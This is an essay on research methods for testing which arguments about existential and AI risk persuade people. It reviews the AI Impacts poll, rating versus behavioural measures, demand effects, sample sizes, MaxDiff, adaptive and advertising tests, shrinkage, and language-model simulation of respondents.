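The 2024 poll by AI Impacts shows how much two of these measures can differ. About 570 Americans took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. They first estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to drive humanity extinct or leave it substantially disempowered. Then they read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the arguments were serious, and the eleventh was a control. The pollsters introduced the control, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

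At first the pollsters listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who read that version, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Those who lowered it often called the argument fairly compelling. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 80 attempts. Estimates rose overall when the pollsters removed the counterarguments, so the pollsters concluded that the counterarguments had caused the earlier fall. They are probably right, though they compared different rounds and did not randomly assign people to the two versions.

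In the largest round, which had no counterarguments, 20 per cent of participants raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent didn't change it. With the ten real arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the arguments worked. If 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in fifteen. The 1.3-point rise also hasn't been adjusted for whatever change followed the text about music.

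The way people entered their answers affected both how often they changed them and how high their estimates were. Some used a slider, some typed a number in a box, and others clicked a button showing a range, such as 5 to 25 per cent. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, and Grace suggests this is because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People with buttons gave much lower estimates from the start. Young's explanation is that the buttons for "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made low answers seem acceptable.

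Buttons also distort the size of a change. The pollsters counted each range as roughly its geometric mean, which is about 2 per cent for the 1-to-5 button and 11 per cent for the 5-to-25 button. A participant whose real estimate rises from 4 to 6 per cent would be recorded as rising 9 points, while one whose real estimate rises from 6 to 24 per cent would be recorded as not changing. Even so, people with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number, which surprised Grace.

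The music argument ranked third of the eleven for being compelling, ahead of eight arguments that AI could ruin humanity, but third from the bottom for raising estimates. All eleven had average ratings between 2 and 3.

The wording of the question may explain some of this. The claim that AI will contribute to music is plausible, and a participant could reasonably find the argument for it compelling without seeing any threat to humanity. A better question would name the conclusion, for instance "How strong a reason is this for thinking that AI could end humanity?" But the wording would not explain why one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to 0. If someone can rate an argument 4 and then lower their estimate that much, the rating can't serve as a measure of persuasion.

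Stated probability is also a flawed measure of persuasion, as the result for expert opinion illustrates. That argument was the worst at raising estimates. Its text mentioned experts who put the probability of human extinction at about 5 per cent, whereas participants' answers averaged 24 per cent, with a median of 11. One commenter on the results suspected that people had moved towards the experts' number. A reader who starts at 24 per cent, believes the experts and comes down to 5 has been thoroughly persuaded, but the poll counts this as a failure. An experimenter could avoid the problem by asking whether the risk is high enough to deserve a large public effort.

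The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as the misuse of dangerous tools. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent came next. Those the pollsters had considered weakest, including the arguments from black boxes and from large impacts, did roughly worst. This ranking is unreliable because the poll, which Grace calls "small and scrappy", divided 500 people among eleven texts, leaving about 45 for each. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on each average is over 4 points, more than three times the average rise.

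### Can readers tell what would persuade them?

People who design health campaigns often choose between messages by asking a sample of the audience how convincing each one is. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of experiments on AI-written messages, warns that people can rate a message as very persuasive in principle without changing their own position. In one study it describes, people rated AI-written messages against vaping higher than human tweets, but the gap narrowed when the researchers labelled the AI-written messages as AI-generated, so the ratings depended partly on who readers thought had written the text.

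Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, checked whether such ratings predict which message works better. He collected 151 comparisons in which researchers had measured both how persuasive people thought two messages were and how much each one actually persuaded. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58 per cent of cases, not significantly better than a coin toss. Across 35 studies, messages' ranks on the two measures were essentially uncorrelated, with an average correlation of −0.05.

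The opposing evidence comes from *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people consider a message and their attitude towards what it recommends. The paper concludes that ratings are useful for developing campaigns. O'Keefe replies that this is a correlation across people, whereas someone choosing a leaflet needs a correlation across messages. The two can differ if, for example, half the readers of each leaflet are already interested in the subject.

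| | Interested readers | Other readers | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of leaflet 1 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Average rating of leaflet 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Sign-ups after leaflet 1 | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Sign-ups after leaflet 2 | 12% | 4% | 8% |

Interested people give higher ratings and sign up more often whichever leaflet they read, so ratings and sign-ups are correlated across readers. But an organisation that prints the leaflet with the higher rating gets three fewer sign-ups per hundred readers than it would with the other leaflet.

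O'Keefe suspects that these ratings mostly measure how ready a person already is to change. Smokers who plan to quit tend to find anti-smoking advertisements convincing, while committed smokers tend to find them stupid. The smokers who plan to quit are more likely to do so later even if the advertisements do nothing. Similarly, a student who is already looking at AI safety courses might rate any leaflet on the subject highly and apply for a course regardless.

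Asking about the reader instead of the text may help a little. Baig, Noar and colleagues (2019), in *UNC perceived message effectiveness*, tested a three-item scale that asks how a message affects the person reading it and an older six-item scale that asks about the message itself. More than 3,500 adults and adolescents rated brief texts about the chemicals in cigarette smoke. The two scales correlated at 0.84, so people who thought a message was good mostly also thought it affected them. In a later experiment with an advertisement against vaping, when the analysis included both kinds of rating, only the ratings of effects on oneself were associated with people's beliefs about risk and their intentions to vape. But this is also a correlation across people, and O'Keefe's objection applies to it just as much.

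A much better method is to compare what the groups now think or intend to do, without asking anyone to judge the text. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared 22 ways of varying a message across 317 studies. The versions differed in effectiveness by very similar amounts whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. So a question about intentions is a reasonable way to choose between two texts, although changing careers demands more than most things people can be asked to do in an experiment.

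### How much of an intention turns into action

Picking the better text is easier than predicting how many people it will recruit. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between people's intentions and their later behaviour, so intentions statistically account for 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour (0.53 squared). But some of that correlation arises because the same circumstances affect both. A graduate with savings and no children is more likely to plan a career change and to carry it out. A text that persuades someone else to plan one doesn't give them savings. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* makes the general point that manipulating a good predictor of behaviour may change behaviour rather little.

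The psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran therefore looked only at randomised experiments and found 47 in which the treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36, a little over half as much.

To apply these figures to a rare action, suppose that 10 per cent of a control group intend to apply for a job and 3 per cent do, and that both depend on an underlying readiness that is normally distributed. Raising everyone's readiness by 0.66 standard deviations increases the share who intend to apply to about 27 per cent. Raising it by 0.36 increases the share who apply to about 6 per cent. Reporting the rise in intentions to a donor would greatly exaggerate what the treatment had achieved.

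A leaflet will probably do much less than that, since Webb and Sheeran included only treatments that had succeeded in changing intentions. If a leaflet moves intentions by 0.1 standard deviations and behaviour by proportionally less, applications would rise from 3.0 to about 3.4 per cent. The main reason to ask about intentions is that the experiment can be much smaller. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, it would need about 1,600 people per group if it measured intentions on a scale, but about 32,000 if it counted applications.

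### Answers that aim to please

After reading a page about human extinction, people who are asked how worried they are can guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Demand effects are changes in people's answers caused by such guesses. They could make an argument look persuasive when readers were only being cooperative. They could also make it look less persuasive than it is, if readers resent an attempt to influence them.

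AI Impacts made the purpose of its poll unusually easy to guess by asking the same question just before and just after the argument. An influential 2021 paper recommends before-and-after questions whenever possible, because they make estimates more precise and seem to do little harm. But *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that this advice rests on six experiments with volunteers who take many surveys. Participants who remember their first answer may repeat it to look consistent, which might partly explain why 65 per cent in the poll did not change their answer.

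The evidence on the size of demand effects is mostly reassuring. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions stressed the group's right to free speech. Across the five experiments, the researchers told randomly chosen participants what they expected to find. This didn't change the results on average, and even paying people to give the expected answers had no consistent effect.

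*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* makes it less likely that online participants fail to please researchers because they don't take in what they read. Some of the 2,254 participants learned the hypothesis, and this changed their beliefs about what the researchers expected. Their own answers stayed the same, including in an experiment meant to change attitudes towards a group. An earlier blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), relays the suspicion that inattention is the reason. If that were true, the same people would also be skimming the arguments in any test of persuasion.

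*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. In a new study, they could plausibly move answers anywhere from 0.46 standard deviations away from the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it, so researchers can't correct for such cues by subtracting a standard amount.

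de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, suggest measuring it within each study. The researcher encourages one random group to answer higher and another to answer lower, and the gap between them gives a bound on how much anyone's wish to please could matter. Across 11 tasks common in economics, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. That is small compared with many effects in psychology, but arguments also have small effects. If answers to a question about the probability of catastrophe have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.13 of that is about 3 points, more than twice the average rise in AI Impacts' poll.

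The risk of mistaking experimenter demand for persuasion is greatest with arguments that don't work. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) asked participants to do the researchers a favour by choosing higher or lower numbers than they normally would. They pushed the two groups they were comparing in opposite directions, which is close to a worst case. Real differences between the groups still showed up, but where there was no true difference, the pressure created a false one in the larger online samples.

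Comparing two arguments with each other is safer than comparing either with an unrelated text. Readers of either argument can guess that the researcher wants them to worry about extinction. If both groups overstate their worry by the same amount to please the researcher, the difference between the groups is unaffected. Readers of an unrelated text, such as a page about bicycles, have no reason to guess this, so any overstatement by the group that read an argument would be counted as persuasion.

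*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the evidence by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. For a test of leaflets, this would mean showing each person one text, not mentioning the other versions, and placing the important question among others about health or schools. A researcher can also ask the question in a second survey a week later, when the leaflet is no longer on the reader's mind. Some political scientists also tell participants a false story about the purpose of the study. Mummolo and Peterson think that such deception may often be unnecessary, and an organisation that hopes to recruit its participants has an extra reason to avoid it. It could instead describe the research as "a study of how people respond to short texts", which is true but vague enough not to reveal the purpose.

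### A career question with a deadline

"Are you interested in a career in existential risk?" is a poor question, because nothing the reader does afterwards could show that the answer was wrong. A usable question names a step and a date:

> Between today and 30 April 2027, how likely are you to apply for a job, fellowship or course of at least four weeks whose main purpose is to reduce the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by AI?

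The possible answers are "certainly not", "probably not", "about as likely as not", "probably", "certainly" and "I have already applied". The last option keeps people who had already applied from being counted as persuaded. Labelled answers avoid the random variation that a slider would add, and the four-week minimum excludes webinars. Second-year students may be unable to apply by April, so a test on undergraduates would need a later date or an earlier step, such as choosing a relevant thesis topic.

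Everyone in the study, including the control group, then sees the same page of current openings. Each participant gets links with a personal code and agrees to let the organisations behind the openings report whether that person applied. The researcher can count clicks immediately and applications after the deadline, without relying on people's memories. The page has to come last because anyone who follows a link may not return to the survey.

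Asking the career question may itself change what people do. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, found that asking people about their intentions influences their behaviour because they don't notice that the question could be persuading them. The influence weakened when the researchers told people that such questions are an attempt to persuade. If everyone answers the career question, applications may rise in both groups, and the totals would then overestimate how many applications to expect from people who only get a leaflet. Asking only a random half of each group would show how large this effect is.

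Having both the answers and the applications allows a more detailed comparison. Prestwich (2015) describes a scheme by Orbell and Sheeran that sorts people by whether they intended to act and whether they acted. With invented numbers for 10,000 people in each group, and leaving chance aside, the result might be:

| | Argument | Control message |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would probably or certainly apply, and did | 80 | 70 |
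| Said so, but did not apply | 720 | 430 |
| Did not say so, but applied | 40 | 40 |
| Did not say so, and did not apply | 9,160 | 9,460 |

The argument produced 300 extra intentions to apply and 10 extra applications. In the control group, 14 per cent of those who intended to apply did so. At that rate, the 300 would have led to 42 extra applications. The new intentions are weaker than the old ones, as one would expect if the people who needed little persuading were already planning to apply.

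### When clicks and applications disagree

Suppose an organisation sends each of two messages to 10,000 readers. Message A gets 4 per cent of them to click, and 5 per cent of those who click go on to apply. Message B gets 8 per cent to click, but only 2 per cent of those apply.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Clicks | 400 | 800 |
| Applications | 20 | 16 |

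Message B gets far more clicks than Message A but fewer applications. This could happen if B is a frightening headline that makes people curious, while A describes the work and attracts mainly people who might do it.

The organisation still can't conclude that A is better, because two equally good messages would often differ by four applications or more. Confirming a difference between 0.20 and 0.16 per cent would take about 176,000 readers per message. It can say with some confidence that people who click on B are less likely to apply than people who click on A, since a gap as wide as 5 per cent against 2 per cent would rarely arise by chance with this many clicks. That is enough reason not to choose B merely because it doubled the traffic. B could still be the better choice if many of the 784 people who clicked on it without applying join a mailing list and apply the following year.

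Counting people who work in the field a year later would make the comparison even harder. If one applicant in ten ends up there, A yields two people and B between one and two. A survey by email would also be biased, because people who took a job in the field are more likely to reply than people who gave up. Looking up everyone's public profile, with their permission, would avoid that bias.

It will take more than one test of leaflets to learn which early measure best predicts applications. An organisation could record career intent, clicks and applications for every text it tries. After thirty or forty texts, it could check whether those that ranked high on intent and clicks also ranked high on applications. This would be a comparison across messages, as O'Keefe recommends, and several groups could collect enough texts sooner by pooling their results.

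## Which designs compare many arguments fairly?

Suppose a university group has ten arguments and wants to know which to put at the top of the sign-up page for an introductory course on existential risk. Six are moral: the deaths of people now alive, the deaths of the reader's family and friends, the loss of future generations, the debt to past ones, humanity's imprudence, and the loss of what may be the only intelligent life. The other four are factual: expert opinion, near misses, the small number of people in the field, and co-benefits. The group has also written a neutral control message.

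The cheapest designs ask students to judge the arguments. The more expensive ones measure what the arguments do to the students who read them.

### Rating several arguments each

In a within-subjects design, every participant sees several messages. Each student might read all ten arguments in random order and rate from 1 to 5 how strong a reason each one gives to take the course. The group then compares the arguments' average ratings.

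A study in which every student rates all ten arguments needs few students. Each one supplies ten ratings instead of one, and because the same students rate every argument, generous and harsh raters don't skew the comparison. If ratings of any two arguments correlate at 0.5 across students, the study needs only a twentieth as many students as one in which each student rates a single argument.

Kim and Cappella turned this idea into a protocol for health campaigns. It has five rules: test many messages, recruit evaluators from the population the campaign wants to reach, use a reliable measure of effectiveness, show each evaluator several messages, and collect enough evaluations of each one. As *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes it, each evaluator gets a random set from the pool, in random order. The protocol ranks a large pool quickly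 and is meant to complement slow trials that test a few messages and track people's behaviour afterwards.

Kim and Cappella checked the last two rules by reanalysing seven studies in which adult smokers had evaluated anti-smoking messages, either public service announcements or written arguments of about 27 words. A message's position in the sequence had little or no effect on its evaluation, and about 25 evaluations per message gave a fair balance between accuracy and cost. If each student rates five of the ten arguments, 50 students can provide 25 evaluations of each.

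Twenty-five ratings per text are enough for a rough sorting. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 25 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way. The eleven texts in AI Impacts' poll all had averages between 2 and 3, so the pollsters would have learned very little about their order from 25 ratings each.

The finding about position is reassuring, but it concerns averages over many random orders. The argument about past generations may still seem weak to a student who has just read about the death of her parents, and the argument from experts may seem more believable after the one about near misses. Random order spreads these effects evenly over the ten arguments without removing them. The ratings therefore apply to arguments read alongside others, whereas a visitor to the sign-up page would read only one.

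The bigger problem is that a rating is a judgement of a text rather than a measure of its effect. Kim and Cappella's *Reliable, valid and efficient evaluation of media messages* (2019) considers such judgements an acceptable substitute for actual effectiveness, but O'Keefe disputes this. A rating study can probably identify an argument that students misunderstand or find offensive, but it can't show that any of the ten arguments would bring in more students.

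### Choosing the best and the worst

In MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), people choose between arguments instead of rating them. A student sees four of the ten arguments, picks the one that gives the strongest reason and the one that gives the weakest, and then does the same with another four. From the two choices in each set, we learn the order of every pair except the middle two, which is five of the six pairs, because the strongest argument ranks above the other three and the middle two rank above the weakest.

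A balanced plan for ten arguments uses fifteen sets of four, in which every argument appears six times and every pair appears together twice. Fifteen sets is a lot for one person, so the group can give each student five at random.

The simplest score for an argument is the number of times people chose it as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. *Perceived effectiveness of text-based tobacco control messages among Chinese young people* uses a similar index, although its 147 participants chose from the whole list of messages at once. A warning about several types of cancer ranked first with an index of 0.285, as 29.9 per cent of participants called it the most effective and 1.4 per cent the least.

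Two other messages in that study had similar scores but different votes. An appeal for a smoke-free campus scored 0.068, with 14.3 per cent of readers picking it as best and 7.5 per cent as worst. A statement that nicotine is addictive scored 0.061, with 7.5 per cent picking it as best and 1.4 per cent as worst. You can't tell from the scores alone that the campus appeal divided readers while the nicotine statement mostly left them indifferent. A warning about asthma got one vote for best and none for worst, so we learn almost nothing about it from the study. MaxDiff avoids that problem by comparing every argument several times in small sets.

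For a more precise analysis, researchers fit a score u to each argument, so that its chance of being the best in a set is eᵘ divided by the sum of eᵘ for the set. If four arguments have scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1, their chances are 53, 20, 20 and 7 per cent. Adding 5 to all four scores doesn't change these chances.

MaxDiff makes people choose between arguments, whereas on a rating scale they could give every argument a 4. Researchers have already used it on messages about AI. But it can only rank arguments relative to each other, so ten excellent arguments could get the same scores as ten useless ones. Adding the control message as an eleventh item would provide a reference point, though the scores would still only reflect what students judge to be a strong reason.

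### One text per student

In a between-subjects experiment, the students are randomly assigned to eleven groups, one for each argument and one for the control message. Each student reads one text and can then sign up. The difference in sign-up rates between an argument's group and the control group estimates the argument's effect on sign-ups, which neither ratings nor MaxDiff can do.

The experiment has to be large enough, and the usual standard has two parts. If two texts are equally good, the test should wrongly report a difference only 5 per cent of the time. If they really differ by the amount that matters, it should detect the difference 80 per cent of the time, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The number of people per group is then

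n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

for two sign-up rates p₁ and p₂, and n = 2 × 7.85 ÷ d² for answers on a scale, where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. For rates of 5 and 7 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,200.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Ten arguments and a control |
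|---|---|---|
| 5% against 7% signing up | 2,200 | 24,200 |
| 5% against 6% signing up | 8,200 | 90,000 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 390 | 4,300 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 | 17,300 |
| 0.05 standard deviations | 6,280 | 69,000 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people. At $2.50 each, even the first row costs about $60,000.

The group can recruit fewer students by making the control group larger than the others, because all ten comparisons rely on it. The best ratio is the square root of the number of arguments, here about 3.2 to 1. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the group would then need about 1,030 students per argument and 3,270 in the control group, or 13,600 altogether instead of 17,300. However, comparisons between two arguments become less precise, so this design is a poor choice for a group that already knows it will use one of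 the ten.

If ten arguments are each compared with a control at the 5 per cent significance level, and none has any effect, there is still about a 30 per cent chance that at least one will differ "significantly" from the control. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by ten, to 0.5 per cent for each comparison, which raises the required sample size by about 70 per cent.

Researchers often use ratings to decide what goes into an expensive experiment. *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs* describes a trial that started from 33 messages and 32 images. Ratings narrowed these down to eight messages, and the researchers then randomly assigned young adults to see either all eight or a control set. A trial like this can show whether the eight messages have an effect as a set, but not which of them caused it. The university group has room for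 only one argument at the top of its page, so it needs to test one argument per student.

### Several wordings of each argument

If the group writes one text about future generations and it does badly, the argument may be weak, or the text may be dull. Recruiting more students will measure that text's effect more precisely, but it won't show which explanation is right.

Wording can matter a lot. The news site Upworthy tested headlines on randomly chosen visitors between 2013 and 2015. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, give two headlines for the same article about Batman's mental health. One got clicks from 1.20 per cent of the people who saw it and the other from 0.27 per cent. This example isn't typical, because they chose it from pairs with clear differences.

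Suppose the sign-up rates of all reasonable wordings of an argument have variance v around the argument's own average. The group draws k wordings and divides n students equally among them. If s² is the variance between students who read the same text, the variance of the estimate is

v/k + s²/n.

More students reduce only the second term. The first one falls only with more wordings. For a sign-up rate of 5 per cent, s² is 0.05 × 0.95, or 475 in squared percentage points. If wordings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the estimate for one argument, in percentage points, is:

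| Students per argument | 1 wording | 5 wordings | 10 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 22,000 | 1.01 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

With one wording, testing ten times as many students hardly reduces the error. Writing four more wordings takes an afternoon and reduces it by two fifths. Kim and Cappella's protocol requires multiple messages because a single text may not represent its category.

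The sample-size formulas above leave out the first term, so they apply only to comparing two particular texts. An analysis meant to compare arguments has to treat wordings as a sample too. Otherwise, one badly written text about future generations can make the argument itself look significantly weaker.

The formula assumes that the wordings are independent draws. Five texts by the same student will share that student's writing habits, so it would be better to have five people write one each from the same list of premises. A group that has already printed its only leaflet doesn't need to test several wordings, because it only wants to know how well that leaflet works.

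### Combining reasons

A student who accepts a moral reason may still need a factual one before acting. A factorial design varies both at once. The group writes texts that each contain one of the six moral reasons or none, and one of the four factual reasons or none. That makes 7 × 5 = 35 texts, including a control with neither kind of reason. The group replaces missing reasons with neutral sentences so that all the texts are the same length.

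Each student now contributes to two comparisons. With 11,000 students, about 1,570 read each moral reason and 2,200 read each factual one, which is enough to detect an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations for each of the ten reasons. The experiment with one argument per student needed 17,300 students.

This design, though, averages the effect of the argument about future generations over the factual reasons that appeared beside it. That average may not be the right estimate if the group plans to use the argument alone. The design is also much worse at finding the best pair. Only about 314 students read each of the 35 texts, so the difference between two texts has a margin of error of 0.16 standard deviations.

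To learn whether two reasons strengthen each other, researchers have to measure an interaction, which is the difference between one reason's effect when the other is present and its effect when the other is absent. In the simplest case, where each of two reasons is either present or absent, 3,140 people are enough to detect an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes 12,560 people, and detecting an interaction half that size takes 50,000.

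Many factorial tests find little difference between versions. *A Web-Based Intervention to Increase Smokers’ Intentions to Participate* reports one that used videos inviting smokers to join a study on quitting. Some versions stressed the benefits of quitting and others the risks of continuing, and some described what people would gain by taking part and others what they would lose by refusing. Neither choice significantly affected how relevant, credible or clear viewers found the video. The average relevance rating was 3.70 with benefits and 3.66 with risks. Those framings present nearly the same facts, so reasons with different premises might produce larger differences, but that is not a safe assumption.

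### Moving students to the better arguments

An experiment with fixed group sizes keeps assigning students to arguments that are clearly doing worse than others. In an adaptive experiment, the researcher checks the results after each batch of students and assigns more of the next batch to the arguments that are doing well. One common method gives each argument a share of the next batch equal to the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best.

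A simpler version works in rounds. With 15,000 students, the group could proceed as follows:

1. Show each of the ten arguments to 500 students and drop the worst five.
2. Show each of the remaining five to another 1,000 and keep the best two.
3. Show each of those two to another 2,500.

Each finalist has then had 4,000 readers, instead of 1,500 in an equal split. At a sign-up rate of 5 per cent, this reduces the standard error from 0.56 to 0.34 percentage points. The risk is that a good argument is eliminated early by chance. If one argument has a true sign-up rate of 7 per cent and the other nine have 5, the best one has about a one-in-twenty chance of being eliminated in the first round.

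The adaptive design is good at finding the winning argument but gives poor estimates of the others. An argument that starts badly by chance gets few further readers, so its final average tends to be too low. This makes the design unsuitable for measuring how much worse the argument about past generations is than the others. To measure how much the winning argument adds, an organisation has to reserve a fixed share of every batch for the control message.

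Changes over time can also bias the comparison. If the last batch arrives just before exams, when few people sign up for anything, the leading arguments will look worse than they are, because a larger share of their readers came in that batch. Comparing arguments within each batch avoids this. The method also needs quick results. Sign-ups come within minutes, but job applications may take months, by which time the experiment is over.

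### A test on the real page

In a field test, each visitor sees a randomly chosen version of the sign-up page. Visitors haven't agreed to be in a study about arguments, so they aren't trying to please a researcher, and the test measures actual sign-ups. This design comes closest to the decision the group has to make.

Testing on a web page also has the fewest participants. A page with 500 visitors a month would take four years to test ten arguments and a control at 2,200 visitors each, or nine months to compare two versions. The group learns little about who the visitors are or why one version did better, and the result applies only to people interested enough to open the page. A student who returns on another device may see both versions.

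Randomisation can fail, even at a site that runs thousands of tests. Jung and An had to discard Upworthy's tests from late June 2013 to early January 2014 because of an imbalance in how the site assigned headlines, identified in a 2024 correction to the archive. It is sensible to count the visitors who got each version before looking at who signed up.

Advertising seems to offer a way round the lack of visitors, since a platform such as Facebook can show ten advertisements to a million people in a week. But when an advertiser compares advertisements with the platform's own testing tool, the platform still chooses who sees each one. Its software predicts who will respond to which advertisement and shows it to those people. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that this can change the size of the measured difference and even reverse it. With invented numbers,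 the result might be:

| | Computer science students | Other students | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument from experts | 480 clicks from 8,000 (6%) | 20 from 2,000 (1%) | 500 from 10,000 (5%) |
| Argument about family | 140 clicks from 2,000 (7%) | 160 from 8,000 (2%) | 300 from 10,000 (3%) |

The argument about family does better with both kinds of student but worse overall, because the platform showed it mostly to people who rarely click on anything like this. The group would see only the overall result, in the last column. Platforms may break results down by age and sex, but they don't reveal the categories their software uses.

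Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common this is in 181,890 such tests on Meta's platforms. They compared the audiences of the different versions on dozens of characteristics, and in 22 per cent of the comparisons the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. In 3,204 tests that instead compared people eligible to see an advertisement with a random group from whom Meta withheld it, the share was 0.16 per cent.

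They also found that the imbalance disappeared when every version had the same objective, target audience, budget, bidding strategy and placement. Only three tests in the sample met all these conditions, and a search over two years found 17 more, so the evidence is thin. Three of the five researchers are Meta employees and a fourth works there part-time. Their defence of the tool is reasonable for an advertiser who will keep using the platform and wants to know how the advertisement and the targeting perform together. It doesn't apply to a group choosing which argument to print on a leaflet, because no software will target the leaflet's readers.

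A fairly easy solution is for the group to run one neutral advertisement that brings everyone to the group's own page, and to randomise the ten arguments there.

### Why the winner looks too good

Suppose all ten arguments get exactly 5 per cent of readers to sign up, and the group tests each on 1,900 students. Each estimate then has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be 1.54 standard errors, or about 0.77 points, above the true rate, and the lowest will be about as far below it. The group could therefore report a winner with 5.8 per cent and a loser with 4.2, and attribute the gap to students' values, when it is due entirely to chance.

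Real arguments do differ somewhat, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree. The argument that comes first usually does so partly on merit and partly by luck, and the luck won't be there next time. The remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average of the ten, which statisticians call shrinkage. If σ² is the variance of the arguments' true rates and e is the standard error of each estimate, the corrected estimate is

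average + [σ² ÷ (σ² + e²)] × (estimate − average).

The group can estimate σ² by subtracting the variance due to chance from the variance it observes. If the ten estimates have a variance of 0.50 and e² is 0.25, then σ² is about 0.25 and the fraction is one half. With an average of 5 per cent, the winner's estimate shrinks from 6.2 per cent to 5.6. Ten arguments are too few to estimate σ² well, so the corrected figure is approximate, but it will usually be closer to the truth than 6.2.

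Shrinkage can change the order of the arguments, including which one comes first, but only when they have had different numbers of readers. For example, an argument with 6.5 per cent from 475 readers has a standard error of 1 point, so its estimate shrinks to 5.3 per cent and falls below that of the argument with 6.2 per cent from 1,900 readers. This matters particularly after an adaptive experiment, where the numbers of readers are very unequal.

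The analysis can also make an argument look effective by chance. With ten arguments, three outcomes and four types of student, a researcher can make 120 comparisons with the control message, and about six will be significant at the 5 per cent level even if none of the arguments works. Checking the results five times at even intervals during the study, and stopping at the first significant one, also raises the chance of a false positive in a single comparison from 5 to 14 per cent.

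Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to change a study after seeing results. Before collecting data, they publicly record the texts, the main outcome, the number of participants, whom they will exclude, which comparisons they will make and when they will stop. They can still explore the data afterwards if they label those findings as exploratory. Jung and An, for example, fixed their main comparisons in advance, dated every later change to the plan and marked an added analysis as exploratory. Preregistration doesn't correct the overestimated effect of the winning argument, though, because the researchers planned from the start to pick the best of ten.

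The group can compare the best arguments fairly by running a fresh round. It takes the best two arguments and the control message, recruits new students, and preregisters a single comparison for each argument. Because the group chose the arguments before seeing the new data, the luck that may have helped them in the first round doesn't inflate the new estimates. Using new wordings of the same premises would make the round more informative. Rethink Priorities, for example, found that messages with "do good better" did worse, but trusted this finding only after a second study replicated it, according to an update on Manifund.

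The group should base the size of the confirmatory round on the shrunken estimate. If the control message gets 4.5 per cent and the group believes its winner gets 6.2, it will recruit about 2,700 students per group. If the winner's true figure is 5.6, it needs about 6,200 per group. With only 2,700, it would probably fail to confirm an argument that works, and might then drop it. Even a round of the right size misses a real difference one time in five.

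### Language models as readers

All this requires thousands of people, so researchers may want to simulate the students with a language model instead. The usual method is to describe a person to the model, show it one of the texts, and ask how that person would answer. Repeating this with many descriptions gives a simulated experiment at almost no cost.

The case for predicting results with a language model began with *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 actual effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. But the experiments covered many subjects, so a model's predictions can be accurate overall just by reflecting which kinds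 of treatment have large effects and which have small ones. The university group needs to rank ten texts that all have the same purpose.

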